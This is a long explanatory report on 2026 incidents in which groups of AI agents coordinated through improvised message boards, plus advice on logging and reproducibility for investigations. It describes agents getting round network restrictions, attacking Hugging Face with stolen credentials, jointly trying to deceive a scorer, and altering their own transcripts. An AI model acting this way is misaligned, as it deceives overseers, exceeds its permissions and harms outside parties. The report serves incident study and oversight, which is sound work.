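The outside researchers who found the pages in late August included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) reports that the two were searching the internet for unauthorised agent behaviour. They recognised that agents had written the pages by the writers' speed and focus on the kind of questions AI companies use in tests. They published on 4 September.

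The researchers could read what the agents had posted but not their chains of thought, so they had to infer much of the story.

| What the researchers observed | What they inferred | What OpenAI said afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| About half the agents had names suggesting OpenAI, and 98.5% of some 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses | The agents were OpenAI's | Confirmed this on 5 September |
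| Over 3,700 agent names appeared within six weeks, and no public test matched the tasks | OpenAI was running the agents internally | Called them "our agents" but did not describe their task |
| Agents shared answers and ways round their restrictions | They were cooperating to gain an advantage that their developers had not intended | Classed the incident as misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions |
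| Visits from OpenAI addresses began on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day | Staff found out and probably stopped the agents | Did not say when it had learned of the activity |

The last inference is the least certain, because a training run may simply end. But the researchers counted 13 addresses registered to OpenAI and attributed another 42 to its employees based on their browsing patterns. On the busiest day, 33 of these addresses visited the wiki. Some staff therefore probably saw the pages in June, whether or not they stopped the agents.

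It is less clear when senior people knew. Unnamed sources told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks before the report appeared, and that some investigators met resistance, including from legal advisers, when they wanted to investigate such activity more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. In its first response to the wiki report, OpenAI said it could not comment on claims it had not been able to review, but it also said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, the company another group of its agents had attacked in July.

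The next day OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to several sites. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes its statement that it had considered the wiki incident "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI had therefore classified the incident before the outsiders published. It had previously reported agents using the internet in unintended ways, and each agent's behaviour on the wiki fit that description. But the description left out that thousands of agents were using one another's work. OpenAI had classified the incident too narrowly, and it told the public nothing that would have let others check its judgement.

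The list of affected sites kept growing as more researchers looked, according to Fortune (2026).

### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The outside researchers believe that the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were a different group from those on the wiki. The attacking agents communicated through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran to supply agents with software packages.

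OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces this message board to tasks that had gone wrong in training. On 8 May an agent without internet access needed online files for a spreadsheet. While looking for a workaround, it happened to leave a file in Artifactory. On 12 May another agent could not find a file it needed, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, partly by using information from the notes.

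Around then, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and gaining internet access that it should not have had. The company's account describes no response to this first warning. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June. That model could read messages that earlier models had left.

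The second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software, and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning. ExploitGym is meant to produce hacking, so the staff may have thought that probing a network was just part of the test.

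On 4 July the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they found. This was a competent response to a faulty program. But by OpenAI's account, the leaders of incident detection and response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. Other staff had identified the board more than a week earlier.

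OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents built a new message board the next day. The repair had not changed what the models had learned. OpenAI later found that during training, agents had occasionally learned to collaborate through improvised channels, and that training had rewarded them for it.

Von Arx has said she doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes her in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, also treats the wiki as an important missing piece of the story. Disclosure might well have made outsiders ask whether other groups existed. But OpenAI's responders knew about a second message board by 27 June and still did not stop the test. They would have needed someone to explain why it mattered that agents were talking to one another.

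### The attack and its discovery

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the episode.

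OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but more than 50 found the main board within a few hours of its first message. By 13 July about 1,200 had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files. One wrote in its chain of thought, "We've found other agents!" (This is not evidence that it felt excited.)

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data by using a particular weakness in a program. Some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness couldn't be used that way. Within hours the agents had found a general way to work out the hidden data without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they began a large joint effort to deceive it. Some hoped to learn more about the scorer from material on Hugging Face. The attack began on 11 July. About 700 agents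 eventually took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by autonomous AI agents. It was right that the attackers were AI agents, but it did not know whose they were. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

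On 19 July OpenAI received another alert about Artifactory. It traced the alert to an ExploitGym test and began stopping the tests, but did not at first see a connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders found login credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them, and it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

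OpenAI publicly called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). That was true, but it described what had happened to the computers, not what had formed among the agents. In its August report, OpenAI acknowledged that agents' behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require several kinds of specialist.

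OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before the attack and had records of the activity, but it failed to classify what it saw. The people who knew about the message board did not convey its importance to those in charge.

Training records contained further evidence, but OpenAI searched them only afterwards. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Someone who counted only unauthorised messages would have seen little change.

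### Familiar explanations of an unfamiliar event

Cotra wrote after the investigation that she had started it with a fundamentally wrong idea of what had happened. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had launched several helpers. When she read that agents were leaving notes for each other, she thought this might be a garbled description of the summaries agents write for themselves, or that agents might occasionally have come across each other's files. She had also assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

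She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group, and that they made considerable efforts to alter the records of what they had done. She had not seen agents try to hide their misbehaviour in such sophisticated ways before.

Cotra's first three assumptions each replaced something strange with something more ordinary, much as students in the playing-card experiment called a red six of spades the six of hearts. Her mistakes suggest that a brief, accurate phrase such as "leaving notes" was not enough to convey what was happening, even to a specialist. They do not show that she would have misread the agents' messages if she had seen them in early July, because she started before OpenAI had released many of the details.

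### The agents hosted by Tencent

In October an informal group of researchers called the Swarmchasers reported agents running on servers of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The agents repeatedly queried Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba, for data on which entrances people use at parks, museums, hospitals and zoos. At Chengdu Zoo, for example, 71% of Amap users went to the north gate. When Amap blocked the agents' requests, they tried other ways to get the data.

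The main activity began on 28 September, and Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026) dates the researchers' preliminary report to 4 October, six days later. That was much faster than the roughly three months outsiders had taken to find the agents on the German wiki. People in the card experiment also recognised an anomaly sooner once they had seen one like it. But the Swarmchasers had the more specific advantage of watching a public web-scanning service on which researchers had already found traces of OpenAI's agents.

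The researchers called the agents a "fleet", meaning many agents doing the same kind of task in parallel. They avoided the word "swarm" because each run looked up one place and they saw no sign that the agents communicated. On 4 October alone they counted 1,810 scans of 213 places, with up to 15 agents apparently active at once, but anyone who inferred an organised group from that volume alone would have raised a false alarm. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* adds that the activity could even have come from a handful of fast agents.

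The researchers had more trouble working out which model the agents ran on. Of the 1,810 scans, 211 carried the label "claude", the name of Anthropic's models, but the researchers thought the code looked more like code from Chinese models, including Tencent's own Hunyuan. When they asked one Hunyuan model what it was, 29 of its 36 answers identified it as Claude.

The researchers then contacted the agents while they were still running. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* explains that one agent had used the word "fleet", which suggested that the agents were reading the researchers' report. The researchers added text to the page, hidden from human readers, that asked the agents about their model, task and operator. One replied that it was Claude. The researchers concluded that this was unlikely and that it was more plausible that Tencent had given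 the agents instructions containing the name. The agent's account of itself was no more reliable than LaMDA's answers had been in 2022.

Tencent responded on 16 October, two days after the full report. According to The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, the company said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and the activity had not come from Hunyuan. It found no evidence of coordination. If this is true, the researchers correctly identified the host and were right that the agents had not formed a group, but their early suspicion about the model was wrong.

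In this case the outsiders noticed the agents, kept records, classified them cautiously and obtained an acknowledgement within three weeks of the first activity. Tencent appears to have failed, because it either did not notice what its agents were doing or did not stop them for days. A columnist in Mint finds it remarkable that loosely organised hobbyists, rather than the makers of these systems, are uncovering so much of this behaviour.

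The Swarmchasers call agents "rogue" if they act outside their intended scope or complete a task in an unintended way. A single agent could do either, so agents can be called rogue whether or not they have formed a group.

### Were the groups more capable than their members?

In the German wiki case, an agent could learn its later questions from another agent that had already seen them, whereas a lone agent had to wait for the test to supply them. Students who sit an exam in the morning can help those who sit it in the afternoon in the same way. The advantage was real, but it required only that agents share information, not that the group have any intelligence of its own.

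The agents on the July message board organised themselves far more elaborately. One became a major coordinator and, by Wijk and colleagues' estimate, sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed parts of their own assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming ownership of a piece of shared infrastructure and for telling one another to wait or stop. These conventions did not always work, and conflicts sometimes broke out.

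Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Their best evidence is what they call self-risking experiments. For example, an agent might damage the program it needed for its own task so that the others could see how the test responded. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task, but the information would stay on the board. An agent working alone would gain nothing from an experiment that ended its run.

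The investigators are less sure how much this organisation achieved. They say it is hard to know, without further experiments, how difficult some of the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped the agents towards their goals instead of distracting them. The agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period studied. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were guarding against, so the agents could apparently have submitted the answers they had worked out on the first evening.

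Agents even warned newcomers not to look at these answers, because they thought that seeing them would lead to disqualification. A false belief thus spread through the message board along with useful discoveries. Human organisations make similar mistakes, so this one does not show that the agents were unorganised. But they spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, so their behaviour is not clear evidence of a superior collective intelligence.

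OpenAI has said that the agents did not develop objectives of their own but pursued the tasks it had assigned and treated restrictions as obstacles, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident' after its agents were discovered* (2026). OpenAI's data support much of this account. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked on a task, which suggests that they looked for help when they were stuck.

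Task-seeking less easily explains why agents took risks for one another. Cotra observed that agents often helped their peers even when doing so had no particular benefit for their own tasks. But agents often recruited for the riskiest experiments among those that had less to lose, because they had little budget left for their tasks or believed themselves already disqualified. The main model's training was also partly intended to improve its ability to work with other agents, so the willingness to cooperate may have been a trained habit that appeared where nobody wanted it.

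OpenAI and the outside investigators also disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report says they were trying to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The investigators' account is more convincing because the agents already had a way to get the answers. It also makes their behaviour look more strategic than an ordinary search for answers, although their ultimate aim was still to pass the test.

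Mowshowitz thinks the wiki may explain another feature of the July message board, where agents often began their messages with "zz". On the wiki, an agent had used a name beginning with "ZZZ" so that the moderator would reach its backup page last. If the habit passed from one group to the other, agents were still following a convention after those that started it had gone. But both groups might have discovered independently that names beginning with z are listed last.

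Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who read some of the wiki messages, told Seetharaman and Satter that they resembled those of an underground network. He fears "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI" more than a single superintelligent system. Such swarms could be a serious danger even if OpenAI is right about the agents' motives. People working together for ordinary reasons can build things that none of them could build alone, and agents may be able to do the same.

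The disagreement is therefore mostly about how the group's abilities arose and how far they went. Researchers could test this by giving two sets of agents the same tasks and total computing power, but letting only one set communicate. If the isolated agents reached as many milestones, the large number of attempts would be enough to explain the results. If only the connected agents reached them, communication would have made the difference. Researchers could then remove the coordinators or shuffle the messages to see whether the group's organisation mattered or the agents merely benefited from a shared store of facts.

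Without such an experiment, the July episode reaches level 1 of the scale adapted from astrobiology, because the agents behaved in a way their developers had neither designed nor predicted. It is hard to rate the episode higher because researchers have not ruled out ordinary explanations. Training had rewarded the agents for working together, and earlier agents had left messages that the main model could learn from. OpenAI should have recognised sooner that the agents had formed an organised group, but there is not yet good evidence that the group was a new kind of intelligence.

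## How much of the 2026 episodes could investigators reconstruct?

Investigators could follow much of the July episode message by message, because OpenAI had kept most of the agents' transcripts as well as the message board. They learned far less about where the behaviour came from. OpenAI had erased an earlier board and locked away the main model, and its agreement with the investigators did not cover the models' training.

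### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI's offices three times between 29 July and 16 August 2026, for about two days each time. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen and a partial copy of the message board. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, all with chains of thought, and about 1.2 million entries from the board.

The second figure overstates how busy the board was. Agents posted by creating folders in Artifactory, using each folder's name as the message. Names had a length limit, so an agent sharing a file had to cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and post each one separately. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages.

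The transcripts were harder to examine. Many ran to millions of tokens, and a million tokens is roughly the length of eight novels. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so AI agents did most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for its models, or about $300 per transcript. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

### Tracing messages to their authors

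The board shows what agents told one another, but not what led an agent to post a message or what others did after reading it. To find out, the investigators searched the transcripts for the action that created a message and for agents that later read it.

The investigators later corrected some natural misreadings. The word PHASEONE kept appearing on the board, and they at first took it for a stage in a joint project. They did not learn until the third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

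The agent that founded the main board was mistaken too. When others began posting, it wrote in its chain of thought that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, apparently not realising that its own messages had inspired them. Someone who had only its transcript might have recorded dozens of independent discoveries, when in fact the other agents had copied the first.

The transcripts also weaken Mowshowitz's suggestion that the habit of starting messages with "zz" came from the German wiki. The tool that agents used to read Artifactory listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put a message at the top, whereas on the wiki it put a message at the end. The founding agent may have got the idea from an entry it had seen on Artifactory whose name happened to start with "zz". The transcripts don't rule out a link between the two groups, because a habit learned in training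 might leave no trace in them.

On the second visit, the investigators used tracing to estimate how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out pieces of files, and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of those 15 to their writers among the 285 or so transcripts they had by then. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. From a larger sample, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a search that evidently missed most of what the investigators needed.

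For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for any transcript that mentioned the board's location, and supplied 1,196. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that created them. For six more, they identified the agent probably responsible but not the action, usually because the transcript had ended or was missing a stretch of activity. They could not find the source of the remaining message. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

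The first of these estimates is reasonable for such a small sample. If other agents had written 5% of the messages, there would be only about a 4% chance of finding one or fewer of theirs in a sample of 100. But the sample cannot show whether 1% or 3% of the messages are missing, and even 1% of 63,000 is 630. The sample also covers only the main board. Agents sometimes communicated through other parts of Artifactory or through outside services, and the investigators believe, on less evidence, that these channels carried a small minority of the traffic.

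### Gaps in the record

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and spaced the other actions evenly between them. If an agent checked the clock at 14:00 and 14:10 and took nine actions in between, they would place one at each minute from 14:01 to 14:09.

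To test the method, they removed known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The test also favoured easy cases, because clock checks tend to come in clusters. The method is good enough to show how the attack grew from hour to hour, but it can't reliably show which of two agents had an idea first if they had it at nearly the same time. Some messages on a smaller board about how to work out the answers have no known time, so it is unclear whether that idea began there or on the main board.

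Resets removed some activity from the transcripts. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated computing environment, which was sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset also took the agent's memory and transcript back to that state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent saw messages that it had clearly written and noted in its chain of thought that it did not remember sending them. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what agents did after finding the board. An unknown share of the transcripts also appear to stop early.

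In the early hours of 12 July, a large number of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know. Because the agents stopped before finishing, the investigators can't tell how many would have submitted a dishonest answer, or whether the group's plans would have worked.

The loss of the earlier board matters more for understanding how such groups form. When OpenAI replaced the Artifactory server on 6 July, it erased every message on the agents' board there. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. In it, an agent discovers on 26 June that others have built a bulletin board, and one of them already seems to be coordinating the rest. Some organisation therefore existed before the July tests began, but nobody can read the messages that would show how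 it developed. OpenAI assured the investigators that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, but that assurance was about the attack. The missing steps may still have mattered to how the group formed.

The investigators also could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it. Nobody could therefore put new copies in the same situation to see whether they organised again, or test whether they would also organise when their tasks were possible. Because the model was encrypted rather than deleted, OpenAI could presumably still allow such an experiment.

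Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every alteration the investigators found was an obvious, small-scale test, but they might have missed a more careful one. They learned about the alterations only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had failed to find them. They think agents are unlikely to have changed the board's messages, but can't rule it out because agents had gained control of a system that ran Artifactory by the day before OpenAI copied the board.

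### Relying on AI analysts

Most of the analysis came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. It picked out passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report. In all, the analysts produced well over a thousand pages.

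The investigators describe several errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human found ten cases, but only three to six were real.

The analysts also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's software and gave it an innocent description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it wrote that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it.

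A second opinion from the same model is weak evidence, because both copies may share a bias. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though no human team could have covered so much material in six days.

The investigators did not have time to read much of the final output from three of the twelve searches. These three searches looked for large joint projects, team structures and attempts to evade security checks. The first two were probably the most relevant to whether the group could do things that its members could not. The published account of the group's organisation relies on other analyses, including one that sorted messages by project. Someone with more time could therefore probably learn a good deal more about the group from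 the same data.

### What the outsiders' records could show

The researchers who studied the German wiki did not have the agents' chains of thought, but they had a public edit history. The main wiki saved every edit longer than 64 characters, and another wiki that the agents used saved those longer than 100. According to collusion.wiki, the researchers used these saved edits to rebuild most of the pages that the moderator had deleted, although a few short ones are permanently lost. The researchers removed personal information and published the data, about 18,000 posts, for others to analyse.

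Their record was better than OpenAI's transcripts in one respect, because the wiki recorded when agents made their edits. On 19 June one agent posted a way round its network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. The dates in many agents' names, such as "OpenAIJul3Watcher", would have been unreliable, because each agent had apparently been told it was running on a different, randomly chosen day.

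Investigators could not tell from the posts whether the agents were being trained or tested, or why the agents acted as they did beyond what they told one another.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and examined the attack largely with its own AI. The security company Elastic reports that safety systems had blocked leading companies' models from processing the evidence. The METR and Redwood investigators ran into the same kind of block, but OpenAI could lift it for them.

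The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It recovered the actions from logs that the attackers had left on a rented computing service outside its network. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that attacks by AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

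This record clearly showed what the attackers had reached. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the finding that the only customer content the attackers accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a similar test. Wijk and colleagues relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for some technical details of the break-in.

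Hugging Face described the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent", according to the blogger skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, but investigators could see from the transcripts that about 700 agents had taken part. The actions alone would look much the same whether one program or several hundred had carried them out, so even a very detailed record of the actions may not show that a group was behind them.

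Hugging Face also had to infer the attackers' motive. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to the test, and quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But when AI analysts examined the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, they judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' runs. The investigators did not check these judgements closely, and the two motives often overlapped.

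| Question | Wiki edit history | Hugging Face's reconstruction | OpenAI's transcripts and message board |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | Over 3,700 names, but no certain count of agents | Not shown | About 1,200 on the board and 700 in the attack |
| When did they act? | Recorded times for saved edits | First and last known actions to the minute | Close estimates for most actions |
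| What did they reach or change outside OpenAI? | Pages on the wiki | Data and systems at Hugging Face | Much of it, with technical details from the companies' timelines |
| Why did they do it? | Only what they told one another | Inferred from what they did | Chains of thought, which may be incomplete or misleading |
| How did training lead to it? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

### The terms of access

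On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators found that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. This explains why so many agents did so, but not why they responded by organising.

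The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement therefore left out the boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators were also not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators could describe the general terms of their access and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They say it had not, except where the report indicates otherwise. The missing details include some information about how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The company also limited the investigators to 30 word-for-word extracts from chains of thought, while their private version had over 100. They paraphrased others,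 sometimes without being sure what the original meant, and readers cannot check the paraphrases against the originals.

Critics objected that the investigation was not independent because a company with these powers had too much control over it. METR and Redwood need companies' goodwill to gain access to future incidents, so they have a reason to avoid offending those companies. Some critics also thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow for an event of this size.

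The investigators admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their claims and conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free credits, and OpenAI twice invited them back when they said their data were incomplete.

This reply concedes much of the criticism. But the published report contradicts OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face and describes their dishonesty at length, so OpenAI evidently did not dictate the findings. Pressure from OpenAI would be more likely to affect emphasis and tone, both of which the investigators edited after receiving its comments. The limits on what the investigators could ask probably kept more information from outsiders than the redactions did.

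### The origin of the behaviour in training

Soon after OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR had proposed a much broader kind of investigation, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already counted 44 incidents in which agents from major companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It wanted companies to log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious ones, or at least review those investigations in depth.

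The proposal would let these researchers read complete transcripts, interview staff, run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would carry out ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepted that this might take weeks or months.

In August the investigators had transcripts and interviews, but no access to the main model or its training data. They therefore could not tell whether particular training runs had strengthened the behaviour, whether it had appeared gradually or suddenly, or whether OpenAI's remedies would remove its cause. They could not find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also kept them from investigating whether agents accepted one another's assignments because OpenAI had trained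 them to collaborate.

Wijk and colleagues also did not check OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded such cooperation, because they did not see the company's report before publication and their agreement did not cover confirming its claims. How much of the July organisation was new is still unclear. The agents might have invented most of it that week, or they might have brought habits from training where nobody expected them. Their transcripts would look similar either way, because a model can use a habit without writing down where it came from.

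METR's later reports on Anthropic cover other matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much greater access this time, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know that the evidence exists but can't examine it.

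The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this study is separate from METR's probe of the hacking incidents. The part of that probe concerning Anthropic, which became public in September, could show whether another company's models misbehaved for similar reasons, but the training of OpenAI's main model would still need its own investigation.

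## What should be recorded while an episode unfolds, and who should keep it?

Before an episode begins, developers have to decide what to record, because they can't know which run will later interest anyone. They can choose records that would let an investigator establish the order of events, run the system again, rule out ordinary explanations and find out how common the behaviour is.

Most existing advice on what to record is about harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers should keep so that investigators can find the causes of an incident, defined as an event that directly or indirectly causes harm. The list covers logs of all the inputs and outputs of each part of the agent, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. It is a good starting point, but emergent behaviour may do no harm,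 so staff need to be able to preserve the same records simply because something has surprised them.

### The order of events

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing each log entry with a timestamp and identifiers for the session and the model or component. In a group of agents, this may not be enough to establish the order of messages, because clocks on different computers can disagree by more than the time between two messages.

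In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a way to order events without synchronised clocks. Each agent keeps a counter, adds one to it at every action, and sends the current number with every message. When an agent receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of the message's number and its own. If agent A sends a message numbered 12 and agent B's counter stands at 5, B's counter becomes 13. Anything that a message influenced will then have a higher number than the message. But an action with a higher number may have nothing to do with the message, so to establish influence, investigators also need to know which messages each agent had read before it acted.

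Developers often leave out this kind of information. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares logging methods by where they record (a whole run, a single call to a model or tool, or communication between agents), what they record and how they capture it. Most methods record single calls well, but fewer record what passes between agents, the agents' reasoning, or the permissions under which they acted. For an unplanned group, communication is the most important to record, and the log should show who sent each message, who received it, and when it was sent and read.

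Some useful records also disappear quickly. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. They installed it on a virtual machine, saved a copy of the disk after each action, and compared successive copies. The richest record was the transcript, in which every entry has an identifier and points to an earlier one. OpenClaw also keeps a separate log of its operations, but its cleanup routine deletes any log file older than 24 hours. If a tool call appears in this log but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript. An investigator who arrives two days late may be unable to check for this.

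### Running the system again

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) defines an agent's state as its goal, the conversation so far, its memory, its tools and the condition of the outside world. A transcript normally captures only part of this. In OpenClaw, for example, the program assembles the text for each model call from instructions, memory files and earlier messages, and does not permanently store the assembled text. Gruber and Hilgert could often only estimate what text the model had received.

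The model may produce different text even from the same state, because it usually picks each token at random, with more likely tokens having a better chance. The random numbers come from a program whose output depends on a starting value, called a seed. Developers can repeat the same choices if they save the seed and keep everything else the same. The table adapts Hydari and Iqbal's account of what else can vary, and adds a row for groups.

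| What can differ | What to save | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The random choice of tokens | Sampling settings and seed | The seed helps only if the probabilities are the same |
| The calculation of the probabilities | Exact model version, hardware, numerical software and batch sizes | Customers of a commercial service usually can't see or control these |
| The text that the harness assembles | The full text of every model call, including memory, retrieved documents and the list of tools | People may have edited memory files between calls |
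| How the harness interprets the output | The harness code, including its rules for retries and time limits | A slow reply can trigger a retry that did not happen before |
| Replies from tools and websites | The replies, and where possible a copy of the database or site | A saved reply is no use if the agent asks a different question |
| Other agents | Their transcripts, versions and settings | One changed message can change all the later ones |

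Customers can still get different texts from the same request when they set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports giving one openly available model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 runs saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight saying "New York City".

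This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A company's server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which it adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting error, though tiny, can change which token is chosen when the top two scores are nearly equal. An agent's behaviour can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the same server.

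*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the graphics chips matter. Models that reason at length are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can change the rest of the chain of thought.

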